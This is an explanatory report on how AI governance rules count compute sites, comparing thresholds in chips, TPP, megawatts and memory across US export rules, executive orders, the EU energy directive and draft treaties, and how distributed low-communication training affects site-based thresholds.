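# Thresholds for counting small and distributed compute sites in AI governance

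## What a counting rule for compute sites does

A counting rule is the part of a law or treaty that determines which compute sites it covers. A compute site is any place where AI chips run, from a single server room to a campus of data centres. No authority could afford to track every chip in the world, so drafters set a size threshold and impose duties, such as reporting or inspection, only on sites above it. Small operations fall below the threshold, and so can a large one spread across many sites. Drafters mostly want to exempt the small operations and cover the large one, but the two can look the same from inside a single room.

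### Chips, clusters and data centres

AI chips are processors for the arithmetic of neural networks, which is mostly multiplying large tables of numbers. To train a model, engineers repeatedly run data through it while the chips adjust its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its output. One chip is far too slow for a large model, so engineers connect many into a cluster that can work on one task. A data centre is a building or group of buildings that houses such clusters with their power supply and cooling.

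*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes the data centres behind advanced models as holding tens of thousands of AI chips. These centres cost so much to build that many AI developers rent computing power from a cloud company. The owner of the chips, the operator of the building and the developer whose model runs there can therefore be three separate firms. Heim and colleagues focus on the legal entity rather than the physical location. A rule that counts sites starts from the location, so regulators must then identify the legal entities involved at each site.

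*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, acknowledges that there is no clear line even between AI chips and other advanced chips. It therefore counts any hardware that could be configured to train or run AI, provided there is enough of it.

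### Why governments want to know where the chips are

Computing hardware is one of the few things that regulators concerned about the most capable models can act on. Ansari (2026) summarizes the reasons in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*: large training runs need physical facilities and a lot of power, governments can restrict access to advanced chips, and arithmetic operations can be counted. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to pose systemic risk. However, the developer reports that number, and Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK all lacked an independent technical means of checking it. With a register of sites, a regulator could at least check whether the developer had enough hardware for the training it reported, or for more.

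Export controls used to depend on where chips were shipped, and an exporter needed a licence to send certain chips to certain countries. But a company can use chips without importing them, by renting them over a network in a third country. In November 2026, the US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) closed part of this gap by extending licensing to chips bound for data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other listed places. Enforcing this rule requires knowing what a data centre contains and whom it serves.

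Verifying a treaty that limits AI development depends most on knowing where the chips are, because inspectors can only monitor hardware they can locate. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) divides the work of such a treaty into three tasks: keeping monitored chips from prohibited use, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that are not monitored.

Electricity is simpler. Ten thousand H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a yardstick, draw about 10 megawatts (MW) day and night with little variation, by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures. The White House order *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data center project as a facility that needs more than 100 MW of new load for AI work. At the same ratio, that is about 100,000 H100s. Malaysia's trade minister has announced that data centers there will have to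 disclose both their chip imports and their power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

### Amounts of computing and rates of computing

FLOP, short for floating-point operations, is a count of arithmetic operations. FLOP/s is the number of operations that hardware can perform each second. FLOP is to FLOP/s as distance is to speed, and confusing the two leads to mistakes about thresholds. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, give the example of an older Nvidia chip, the A100, which can perform 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Running at that rate for a week, it would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

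An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second at the same precision. An H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware with that rate, so one A100 counts as roughly a third of one. At full speed, about 1,700 H100s would reach the EU's 10²⁵ FLOP in ten weeks. Real training never runs at full speed. At half speed, the same chips would need twenty weeks, or twice as many chips would need ten. Because a longer run can make up for less hardware, a limit on total compute does not by itself determine how large a site must be before it matters.

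American export law uses a different score, total processing performance (TPP), which also takes account of the length of the numbers:

TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second) × (bit length)

The factor of 2 counts each multiply-accumulate step as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. For the H100, Scher and colleagues get 989 × 16 = 15,824. Another figure in use, 15,832, is calculated from the chip's speed on 8-bit numbers and differs only because of rounding. Multiplying by the bit length keeps a chip from scoring twice as high just because it handles numbers half as long at twice the speed. Aggregate TPP is the sum of the scores of all the chips in a group.

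### Thresholds on a run, on a site and on a holder

The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP applies to the total compute used in a training run, wherever the run took place and however long it lasted.

A site threshold applies to installed capacity, whether used or idle. The best-known example was in the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), which, in Ansari's summary, required reporting for clusters capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second with networking above 100 gigabits per second. That is about 100,000 H100s at 16-bit speed, which would draw close to the 100 MW in the permitting order, though the two figures are unrelated. President Trump rescinded Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Heim and Koessler point out that a threshold of this kind applies to the mere possession of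 hardware, which its owner may use to train models or only to run finished ones.

A holder threshold adds up the compute that one person or company owns, buys or can use. The American rule of November 2026 sets a threshold of this kind. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), its limit of 12 million aggregate TPP, or about 760 H100s, applies to the access that a data centre gives to a listed company. An earlier American rule, never enforced and now rescinded, counted purchases. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) explains that it would have let each recipient receive chips totalling up to 26.9 million TPP in a calendar year under a licence exception.

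Counting rules for compute sites apply thresholds to sites and to holders, often to support a threshold on training runs. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, four give figures, and three of those pair a limit on training runs with a limit on hardware. Scher and colleagues give the reason for pairing them: if the unmonitored hardware is slow enough, a prohibited run on it would take too long to be worth trying.

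### The five parts of a counting rule

Any such rule has five parts, even where the drafters have packed several of them into one sentence.

The measure is the quantity that an official adds up. It might be a number of chips, H100-equivalents, TPP or megawatts.

The site boundary determines which equipment belongs to one site. Works on treaty verification define this boundary differently. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses "data center" for a physical space that houses computing hardware. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) calls a data centre "large-scale" if it has the computing power of thousands of high-end chips, even if those chips are in many locations. A figure taken from one work would therefore refer to something different in the other.

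The aggregation rule determines when an official must add separate sites, owners or periods together before looking at the total. The floor is a size below which a unit is left out of the sum, which lawyers call a de minimis exclusion. The threshold is the figure that the total is then compared with. People often confuse it with the floor because both are small-looking numbers preceded by "below", but the floor applies to each unit before the addition.

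Scher and colleagues' definition of a covered cluster combines measure, linkage and figure, with a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. Their example is three servers of eight H100s each in the same building, which exceed the threshold together but not individually.

### Four rooms of twelve chips

In a hypothetical case, four rooms, A to D, each hold 12 H100s, and a rule covers anything above 16. Rooms A and B are in the same building. Room C is in another building on the same campus, and room D is in another town, with a fast data link to C. A company owns the chips in A, C and D, and a university owns those in B.

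| Site boundary | Aggregation rule | Totals to compare with 16 | Chips covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Room | None | 12, 12, 12, 12 | None |
| Building | None | 24, 12, 12 | 24 (A, B) |
| Campus | None | 36, 12 | 36 (A, B, C) |
| Room | Add rooms with a fast link | 12, 12, 24 | 24 (C, D) |
| Room | Add rooms with the same owner | 36, 12 | 36 (A, C, D) |
| Building | Add buildings where the same owner has chips | 48 | 48 (all) |

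The chips are in the same places in every row, but the rule covers anywhere from none of them to all of them. Two rows have the same total of 24 but cover entirely different rooms. In the last row, the university's chips are covered only because they share a building with the company's.

The other parts of the rule can change the result just as much. If the rooms held A100s and the rule measured in H100-equivalents, all 48 chips together would count as about 15, which is below the threshold under every row of the table. If the rooms held H100s but the rule excluded any room with fewer than 16 chips, no room would enter a sum, and the aggregation rules in the table would have no effect. Excluding only rooms with fewer than four chips would change nothing. The threshold of 16, which is the part people would argue about in public, therefore means very little until the rest of the rule is known.

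### Missing a site that matters, burdening one that does not

A counting rule can fail by leaving out a site that matters for its purpose, or by imposing duties on a site that does not. Heim and Koessler note that a low threshold for training runs may be overinclusive and a high one underinclusive. The same holds for sites, and the number covered rises steeply as the threshold falls. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate by Pilz and Heim of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 MW, roughly the power draw of 100 H100s. Many of these contain no AI chips, but someone would have to confirm that. Lowering the threshold from 10,000 H100s to 100 would multiply the number of sites to examine by roughly 8 to 90.

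Some errors in a counting rule can't be fixed by changing the threshold. Suppose that in the four-room case the regulator cares only about chips that can work together on one task, and that only the link between C and D makes this possible. A rule that counts by building then wrongly covers A and B, which are unrelated, and misses C and D. Changing the threshold doesn't help, because any threshold low enough to cover C and D, at 12 chips each, also covers A and B. A rule that adds up chips across linked rooms covers C and D and leaves out A and B, with the threshold still at 16.

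How much each error matters depends on what the count is for. For overseeing training runs, Heim and Koessler want the threshold to be only an initial filter, followed by closer evaluation. An unnecessary entry on the list is then a correctable nuisance, and a missed server room matters little as long as the runs of concern need thousands of chips. That condition is empirical and may not always hold.

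Scher and colleagues, at the other end, believe that a single superintelligence built anywhere could kill everyone. They therefore think missing even one site may be unacceptable, and they accept a great deal of inspection to avoid it. Their threshold of 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, is still high enough that private individuals would very rarely cross it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also covers treaties, but it uses a threshold of thousands of chips and allows that hundreds of thousands might be more practical, because checks on small-scale use would intrude into weaker clusters and even consumer hardware. The disagreement is partly about how dangerous a small site is, which no counting method can settle.

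Export officials also have a commercial interest to weigh. The Bureau of Industry and Security's announcement of the November rule, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), commits the agency to the worldwide adoption of American technology as well as to its protection. Every needless licence hinders that adoption. What counts as a miss also differs here, because a huge data centre with no listed customer is harmless for this purpose, while a modest one that serves a listed company may not be.

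For electricity, missing a server room matters very little. A site drawing 100 kilowatts is one of the millions of mid-size commercial customers that Koopmanschap and Barten mention, and the utility meters it anyway. The American permitting order even reverses the usual incentive to avoid being counted. It is meant to ease regulatory burdens for large projects, so a developer with 90 MW has a reason to want to be counted as having 100.

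## Measuring a single site: the unit and the boundary

The White House's permitting order measures a data centre in megawatts, the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues measures a cluster in H100s, and the American export rule of November 2026 uses TPP. To compare such figures or choose one for a new rule, a drafter has to know how much hardware each represents. The drafter also has to decide which hardware to count, and American and European law differ considerably on this.

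### What each unit tracks, and who can observe it

An inspector can count chips by walking along the racks and check the count against invoices. According to Ansari, cloud companies already store the type of chip behind each customer's work, the hours used, the network layout and the power draw. But each provider's records cover only its own customers, and a company that runs its own chips on its own premises has no provider. The main weakness of a plain count is that chips differ so much in performance. AMD's MI325X has a TPP score about a third higher than the H100's, and the score of Nvidia's B300 is more than three times the H100's.

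Operations per second are closer to what matters for training, which is how fast a site could complete a run. No meter shows this figure, so an official calculates it by multiplying the number of chips by the peak speed on the manufacturer's data sheet. The measure therefore still requires a chip count, plus a list of chip models. Rules use peak speed, although real speed is lower, because the peak depends on the hardware and not on what the owner is running. H100s contain counters that record the operations they perform, but these would measure use, not capacity. Nvidia also designed the counters for debugging, and Ansari considers them the weakest of the metering designs against an owner who wants to mislead the regulator.

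TPP is the same calculation multiplied by the length of the numbers. Its advantage is mostly legal, because exporters already need the score to find out whether a chip requires a licence. TPP derives from the manufacturer's own performance claims, according to a second analysis of the November rule in the National Law Review (2026), so it is no more independent than the data sheet. Accelerator memory, the fast memory attached to each AI chip, is likewise a chip count multiplied by a data-sheet figure, which is 80 gigabytes (GB) for a standard H100.

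Electrical capacity is the only one of the five measures that someone outside the building routinely knows. The utility sized the connection and meters the supply, but it doesn't know what the electricity is for, so even an accurate megawatt figure doesn't show whether the building contains AI chips. Ansari points out that a heavy computing load might be AI training, climate simulation, molecular dynamics or financial modelling, and that no published study gives the rate of false alarms when officials judge by power alone.

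A megawatt figure may also refer to the whole facility or only to its computing equipment. Power usage effectiveness (PUE) is the ratio of total facility power to computing power. TechTarget's *Regulation watch*, an interview with the management scholar Subodha Kumar, describes a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 as excellent and anything above 1.7 as poor. A facility with a total supply of 10 MW has about 9.1 MW for its servers at a PUE of 1.1, but only 5.9 MW at 1.7. If a rule sets a 10 MW threshold without specifying whether it applies to facility or computing power, the amount of hardware it covers is uncertain by about a third.

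### How the units change with new chips

The limit of 12 million TPP in the November export rule equals about 758 H100s, but only 334 of the newer B200s or 223 B300s by the National Law Review's count. Nvidia sells both newer chips in racks of 72, so five racks of B200s or four of B300s exceed the limit. Nobody has amended the rule, but it covers smaller sites with each new generation of chips.

The number of servers needed to exceed Scher and colleagues' threshold of 16 H100-equivalents also depends on the chip. Two servers with eight H100s each meet the threshold exactly but don't exceed it. A single server with eight B200s exceeds it, because its TPP score of 288,000 is equal to about 18 H100s.

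Thresholds in chips or megawatts drift in the opposite direction, becoming looser as hardware improves. If the treaty draft had set its limit at 16 chips, a room with 16 B300s would have complied, even though its TPP score equals that of about 55 H100s. A 10 MW limit likewise allows more computing as chips perform more operations per watt.

The best unit for a threshold depends on the purpose of the rule. A rule about the electricity grid should use megawatts, because a 10 MW load puts the same burden on the grid however much computing the chips do. For a rule about training, a threshold set in computing power will cover smaller rooms as chips improve. This is mostly welcome, since the same computing is just as useful in fewer boxes, but it creates administrative work as ordinary servers get faster and more universities and mid-sized firms cross a threshold that was not originally meant for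 them.

A threshold set in any hardware unit will need revising, even if the unit itself is stable, because no hardware unit corrects for better software. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that the computing needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Even at the low end, a site that was too slow to matter when the threshold was set could matter two years later with the same chips.

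### Why a memory limit has been proposed beside a processing limit

Processing speed determines how long a job takes, but a site can't do the job at all without enough memory, because a model's parameters have to be in the chips' memory while the chips work on them. A parameter stored as a 16-bit number takes up two bytes, so a model with 500 billion parameters needs 1,000 GB just to hold them. Barnett estimates that the parameters of the largest openly available models take up about that much memory.

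Training needs several times more memory than running a finished model. For every parameter, the chips also have to store the latest correction and some running averages that the training software uses to work out the next one. A common arrangement takes about 16 bytes per parameter in total. Sixteen H100s have 16 × 80 = 1,280 GB between them, which gives these upper bounds:

- for running a model with 16-bit parameters, 1,280 billion bytes ÷ 2 = 640 billion parameters
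- for training one in the common arrangement, 1,280 billion bytes ÷ 16 = 80 billion parameters

The practical bounds are lower because the data being processed also takes up memory. A longer run can make up for slow chips, but not for having too little memory to hold the model.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Rahman (2026) recommends registration for clusters above a limit on processing, memory or both. The reason is that low-communication training, in which separate groups of chips exchange updates only occasionally, has weakened the assumption that large models need large clusters. One version of Scher and colleagues' definition covers a cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents of processing or more than 1,280 GB of memory.

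The two limits coincide for standard H100s, since sixteen of them have exactly 1,280 GB of memory, but they differ for other chips. The H200 is an H100 with 141 GB of memory instead of 80 GB, and the National Law Review gives both chips the same TPP score. A room of H200s therefore exceeds the memory limit at ten chips but the processing limit only at seventeen. Without the memory limit, the rule would treat a room of H200s the same as a room with an equal number of H100s, although the H200s can hold a model nearly twice the size.

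A memory limit would work badly alone because it could cover a room full of old, slow chips that has plenty of memory but would need decades to train a large model. Adding a limit on computing speed would not exclude that room if the two limits were joined by "or", as they are in that version of the treaty draft. Joining them with "and" would cover only sites that exceed both limits, which is a much narrower rule.

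The case for measuring memory is stronger when the concern is the use of finished models. Barnett observes that a model trained on 10,000 or 100,000 chips may run on only a few. A threshold on operations per second high enough to exempt ordinary businesses would miss such a small cluster, but a memory threshold could catch it, since the cluster has to hold the whole model in memory. Barnett also mentions capping the memory of unmonitored clusters as one possible response to distributed training. If that proved insufficient, governments could lower the permitted size of unmonitored clusters, which he expects to be harder and more intrusive.

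A memory threshold also becomes outdated, because newer chips carry more memory and developers have learned to store parameters in fewer bits. At 4 bits each, the same 1,280 GB holds about 2.5 trillion parameters, four times as many as at 16 bits. A threshold in gigabytes therefore needs the same periodic review as one in TPP.

### Six figures converted

The table treats every site as holding only H100s. Each chip counts for 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second, 15,832 TPP, 80 GB of memory and 1 kilowatt (kW) of electricity. The power figure follows Koopmanschap and Barten's ratio of 10 MW to 10,000 chips.

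| Figure | H100s | Operations per second | Aggregate TPP | Memory | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 16 | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ | 0.25 million | 1,280 GB | 16 kW |
| 500 kW | 500 | 4.9 × 10¹⁷ | 7.9 million | 40,000 GB | 500 kW |
| 12 million TPP | 758 | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | 12 million | 61,000 GB | 760 kW |
| 10 MW | 10,000 | 9.9 × 10¹⁸ | 158 million | 800,000 GB | 10 MW |
| 50 MW | 50,000 | 4.9 × 10¹⁹ | 792 million | 4 million GB | 50 MW |
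| 10²⁰ operations per second | 101,000 | 10²⁰ | 1,600 million | 8.1 million GB | 101 MW |

The electrical figures are the least certain. If each H100 draws 1.5 kW, including its share of the servers, networking and cooling, then 10 MW supports only about 6,700 of them, and 10²⁰ operations per second needs about 150 MW. The 50 MW row is there for scale and does not come from a rule. According to the National Law Review, the Bureau of Industry and Security used the 10 MW figure in May 2025, when it advised exporters to look more closely at data centres above that size.

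The largest figure in the table is more than 6,000 times the smallest. The EU's reporting threshold of 500 kW and the American export limit of 12 million TPP are similar in size, although the first concerns energy use and the second concerns Chinese access to American chips.

Converting to H100s also makes the treaty proposals easier to compare. Scher and colleagues set their threshold at 16 H100s. Koopmanschap and Barten list two other proposals, which limit processing speed. In the one they label Miotti, regulation begins at 10¹⁷ operations per second (about 100 H100s) and prohibition at 10¹⁹ (about 10,000). Both thresholds are ten times higher in the one they label Aguirre. Regulation therefore begins at anywhere from 16 to about 1,000 H100s in the treaty proposals that give a hardware figure. Aguirre's threshold for prohibition, 10²⁰ operations per second, is the same level at which Executive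 Order 14110 required only a report.

### What 10²⁰ operations per second leaves open

The 101,000 H100s in the last row assume 16-bit operations, but the order referred only to "integer or floating-point operations" and gave no bit length. An H100 works about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so about 50,500 chips would reach 10²⁰. Nvidia also advertises a speed twice as high again when half of the numbers in a table are zero, because the chip can skip them. With this feature, called sparsity, about 25,300 chips are enough. An owner who counts each multiply-accumulate step as one operation instead of two could have 202,000 H100s before reaching 10²⁰ at 16 bits.

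That is an eightfold range for a single model of chip, and newer chips widen it. A B200 performs about 2,250 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 9,000 trillion at 4 bits, so a site would need about 44,400 B200s to reach 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, or 11,100 at 4 bits.

TPP avoids this problem for chips whose speed doubles each time the bit length halves, but the B300 does not follow that pattern. By Nvidia's specifications, it is 50% faster than the B200 at 4 bits but no faster at 16 bits. TPP uses the precision that gives the highest result, so the B300 scores 13,500 × 4 = 54,000. At 16 bits it would score only 36,000, the same as the B200. A site therefore reaches the limit of 12 million TPP with either 223 B300s or 334 B200s, but the B300 site has only two thirds of the 16-bit speed.

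Whether that is a fault depends on the precision developers use for the work in question, which changes over time. A drafter can keep the number's meaning stable by writing "at 16 bits, without sparsity, counting a multiply-accumulate as two operations", but would have to revisit that wording if training moved to fewer bits.

### The cluster definition of 2023

Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to define which computing clusters had to be reported, and supplied an interim definition. Under that definition (Federal Register, 2023), a cluster had to be reported if its machines were in a single data centre, were "transitively" connected by data-centre networking of over 100 gigabits per second (Gbit/s), and together had a theoretical maximum capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

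The single-site condition leaves out any cluster that spans two data centres, however fast the connection between them. The order also does not specify how large one data centre can be. A campus might have four halls with 30,000 H100s each, all on one network. If the campus counts as one data centre, its capacity is about 1.2 × 10²⁰ operations per second at 16 bits, and the owner must report it. If each hall counts as a separate data centre, each has a capacity of about 3 × 10¹⁹, and the owner does not have to report any of them.

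"Transitively" means that if machine A has a fast link to B, and B has one to C, all three belong to the same cluster even without a link between A and C. The condition excludes sites whose machines communicate more slowly, and it divides a building with several unconnected networks into separate clusters. A cloud company with two separate groups of 60,000 H100s in one building would have two clusters of about 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per second, neither of them reportable. This is defensible for a rule about training runs, since the company would have to rewire the building before both groups could work closely on one model. The failure to specify where to measure the 100 Gbit/s is harder to defend. The figure could refer to one port, all the ports of a server together or the connection between racks, and these can differ severalfold.

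The capacity condition does most of the excluding. At 16 bits it would have left out a site with 50,000 H100s drawing 50 MW.

The words "for training AI" can be read in two ways. If they describe the cluster's purpose, a data centre that only runs finished models is outside the definition at any size. If they specify which speed to measure, namely the speed the chips reach in the kind of arithmetic used in training, they don't exclude any data centre because of its use. Heim and Koessler's comment that such a threshold applies to the mere possession of hardware fits the second reading better.

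The order used the same definition in a provision on American cloud companies, which were to report when foreign customers trained large models that could help in cyberattacks. Until the Commerce Department decided otherwise, a model fell under this provision only if it needed more than 10²⁶ operations and the customer trained it on a cluster that met all the conditions. The boundary had a larger effect here because it excluded both the hardware outside the definition and any training run on that hardware, no matter how many operations the run used.

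### The proposed rule of 2024

In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the Commerce Department, proposed a lasting definition. The notice in the Federal Register (2024) keeps the figure of 10²⁰ but drops the requirement that the machines be in a single data centre. It raises the networking speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s. It also specifies that capacity is measured without sparsity and that a multiply-accumulate counts as two operations. The bureau does not explain in the notice why it dropped the single-site requirement or raised the networking speed.

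Without the single-site condition, a cluster's boundary depends on its network rather than its buildings. The four halls of 30,000 H100s now count as one cluster if their network is fast enough, however "data centre" is defined. Two buildings in different towns might also count as one. But the text still requires "data center networking" and doesn't specify whether a long-distance fibre link between two towns qualifies. Drafters who wanted to include or exclude such links would have to do so explicitly.

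The higher networking speed narrows the rule by excluding clusters with connections between 100 and 300 Gbit/s. These are probably older clusters, since Rahman gives 400 Gbit/s or more as the standard in modern data centres. Stating how to treat sparsity and multiply-accumulates removes two of the uncertainties about the 10²⁰ threshold. The bit length is still uncertain, so the threshold could be either 50,500 or 101,000 H100s.

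The proposal applies to American citizens and permanent residents, to organizations formed under American law, including their foreign branches, and to anyone located in the United States. Universities and research centres count as companies. The proposal does not cover a foreign company's cluster abroad, whatever its size. Covered owners would report every quarter and include clusters they planned to acquire or build within the next six months, so the regulator would learn of a large site before it began operating. Once an owner had nothing left to report, it would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

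Few owners would have had to do any of this. The bureau estimated that zero to 15 companies exceeded its thresholds for models and clusters, and that the total burden would be 5,000 hours a year, or about 330 hours per company if there were 15.

Neither definition is in force. President Trump revoked the 2023 order through Executive Order 14148, as his report to Congress confirms (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). Ansari mistakenly attributes the revocation to Executive Order 14179. The proposed rule was meant to carry out the revoked order, and the Commerce Department seems to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn it.

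### Europe's threshold of 500 kilowatts

The EU applies its threshold to the whole facility, regardless of the kind of computing inside. Under the Energy Efficiency Directive, as adopted in 2023, owners and operators of data centres with an installed IT power demand of at least 500 kW must report their energy performance every year. Delegated Regulation 2024/1364 lists what they must send to a European database. Specifying installed IT power removes one ambiguity in a bare megawatt figure, because it covers servers, storage and network equipment but not cooling.

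The threshold has no condition about chips, network speed or training. A hall with 500 H100s is at the threshold, although it has only one two-hundredth of the capacity that the American definitions required. A bank's server hall with no AI chips is also at the threshold. The resulting list would be much too long for a regulator interested in AI, but a site would not drop off it because of a slow network or an argument about bit length. The list would also include little information about computing, because the measures Kumar describes in TechTarget's interview concern matters such as power, water and carbon. A regulator would learn where the large buildings are but would then have to ask what they contain.

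EU law defines a data centre as a structure or a group of structures, so a campus can count as a single data centre. This definition handles the four halls better than the American order did, but someone must still decide when neighbouring buildings form a group.

The EU directive excludes data centres below 500 kW. A cluster of 16 H100s uses about 16 kW, roughly a thirtieth of that threshold. The directive also exempts data centres that serve only defence or civil protection. This second exclusion is tolerable in energy statistics, but a treaty on AI development that copied the EU's definition would omit the sites that rival governments most want to know about.

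According to TechTarget, the European Commission is preparing a wider package on data-centre efficiency, with a rating scheme and a minimum standard. The package could change the 500 kW threshold or attach further duties to it.

The American permitting order also uses electrical capacity, but it counts only new load for AI work. If the owner of a 300 MW data centre replaced its ordinary servers with AI chips and stayed within the existing power supply, the conversion would add no new load and so would not be a project under the order. This rule suits the order's purpose, but a definition of large AI sites based on it would miss every site that was already connected.

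### Who should report in a colocation building

In a colocation data centre, customers install their own servers and rent space, power and cooling. An investment fund may own the building and lease it to an operator, who rents parts of it to several tenants. A tenant may be a cloud company that sells computing time to its own customers. When a rule requires a site to be reported, any of these parties could be the one to report it.

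The EU places the reporting duty on the owner or operator of the data centre, who has the energy data. Executive Order 14110 placed it on whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster, which in a colocation building normally means the tenant. An AI developer that rented time on the tenant's machines did not possess the cluster, so it would not have had to report it, even if it was the only user.

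The choice also affects what counts as a site. Suppose a building has ten tenants with 300 kW of equipment each. The building as a whole has 3 MW, six times the EU threshold, so its operator has to report if the building is the unit. If each tenant is the unit, there are ten sites of 300 kW and nobody has to report. The American order of 2023 would also have counted the tenants separately, because they share a data centre but not a network, and so their machines are not one cluster.

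The building's owner is the easiest party to find because property registers list owners. But an owner who leases out the whole building may know little beyond the rent and the size of the electrical connection. The operator knows who the tenants are and how much power each has contracted for. It usually doesn't know which chips are in their servers, and tenants pay partly for the assurance that it won't look. The tenant knows which chips it has, how many there are and how they are connected. But tenants are more numerous, and some are foreign companies that a national regulator will struggle to reach.

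The November export rule gets information from operators without giving them a reporting duty of this kind. The seller of the chips has to obtain details of the data centre's own checks on its customers. According to the National Law Review, if the data centre can't or won't provide them, the seller is presumed to know that the chips are destined for restricted use unless it resolves the doubt first. Operators cooperate because they want the chips, so the rule works much less well for a data centre that is already full than for one that is still buying.

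For a register of sites, it makes most sense to divide the reporting duty by what each party knows. The tenant, or whoever else holds the chips, should report how many there are, what model they are, and how they are networked. The operator should report the building's location, its installed IT power, and the name and contracted power of each tenant. The owner needs to report only if it runs the building itself. Both reports must carry the same site number, or the regulator will count the hardware twice.

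The divided duty also gives the regulator a simple check. If one of the ten tenants declares 40 H100s, which need about 40 kW, the regulator can ask what the other 260 kW are for. They may well power ordinary web servers. If the tenant is abroad and doesn't reply, the regulator still has the operator's report and can question the operator, which is within its jurisdiction.

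## What separate sites can do together

A threshold on single sites works only if the computing that matters has to be in one place. The 2023 US executive order reflected this assumption when it defined a cluster as machines in one data centre with links above 100 Gbit/s. The assumption used to be safe, because training a large model over ordinary internet connections would have taken thousands of years. Since 2023, engineers have cut the amount of data that machines must exchange during training several hundredfold, and some have trained models on machines spread over three continents. How much this weakens a site threshold depends on how large such training runs can become and on what the threshold is meant to catch.

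### Why training usually needs fast links

The usual way to split a training run among many chips is data parallelism. Each group of chips holds a complete copy of the model and processes a different part of each batch of training data. It uses that part to calculate a gradient, a list with one number per parameter indicating how to correct it. The groups average their gradients and all apply the same correction, so the copies stay identical. A large run repeats this process, called a step, hundreds of thousands of times.

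No group can start the next step until it has the average, so its chips sit idle during the exchange. Inside a data centre, chips update one another several times a second, according to Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet*. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a review by a research institute that tracks AI trends, calculates how long the same procedure would take over home broadband. For the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, sending and receiving one gradient at 60 megabits per second (Mbit/s) would take about eight days. With some 235,000 steps, the run would last about 5,000 years.

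### Exchanging updates less often

Low-communication training lets each site work alone for a while. Most recent versions build on DiLoCo, a method from 2023, which proceeds in rounds:

1. All sites start with the same parameters.
2. Each site trains its own copy on its own data for a fixed number of local steps, without contacting the others.
3. Each site subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with and sends the difference.
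4. The sites average these differences, correct the shared parameters accordingly, and begin the next round.

For M sites, the average is Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ), where θ are the shared parameters and θₘ are site m's parameters after its local steps. The correction in the last stage also carries over some momentum from earlier rounds, which produces a much better model than simply averaging the copies.

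With 500 local steps per round, the sites exchange updates one five-hundredth as often, and according to Epoch AI the model is only slightly worse. Engineers can also shrink each update by storing its numbers in fewer bits, or by sending only the largest changes and saving the rest for later rounds. They can send an update in pieces while training continues, so the chips spend less time waiting.

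The drawback is that the copies drift apart between exchanges, which makes their average a less useful correction. This gets worse with more sites. Epoch AI estimates that going from one site to eight is equivalent to losing a third of the training compute, and that 10,000 sites would need about six times as much compute as a single site to get the same result. The second figure is a very long extrapolation from the first.

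Google's researchers are more optimistic. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compares ordinary training with a version that used eight separate groups of chips, for models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters. The results were about equal at every size. On a set of text tests, the 5-billion-parameter model averaged 69.8 with separate groups and 70.1 with ordinary training. The researchers also report that the separate groups compare more favourably as models grow, though 9 billion parameters is small by current standards.

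One slow or broken site can also hold up all the others. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* lists this as a weakness of the original method, along with exchanges that are rare but still large. Douillard and colleagues deal with such delays by having a central server carry on with whichever groups have reported. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips with frequent failures, their system spent 88% of the time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training. Google is mainly interested in reliability in very large installations, so this research would continue even if nobody wanted to train on small sites.

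### The bandwidth of INTELLECT-1

INTELLECT-1 is a model with 10 billion parameters that the company Prime Intellect and its partners trained in October and November 2024. Jaghouar, Ong and colleagues (2024), in *INTELLECT-1 Technical Report*, describe a run on servers of eight H100s each, in up to eight data centres. Each server made 100 local steps, which took about 38 minutes (2,280 seconds), and then exchanged an update with 8 bits per parameter. The servers passed partial sums around a ring and then passed the result around again, so each sent nearly twice the size of the update:

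- data sent per exchange: 2 × 10 billion × 8 bits = 160 Gbit
- average over 38 minutes: 160 Gbit ÷ 2,280 s ≈ 0.07 Gbit/s, or 70 Mbit/s

If the same servers had exchanged ordinary 32-bit gradients after every step, the figures would have been:

- data sent per exchange: 2 × 10 billion × 32 bits = 640 Gbit
- average over one step of 22.8 seconds: 640 Gbit ÷ 22.8 s ≈ 28 Gbit/s

The difference is a factor of 400, the same reduction Jaghouar and colleagues report. Exchanging less often accounts for a factor of 100, and using fewer bits accounts for the remaining factor of 4.

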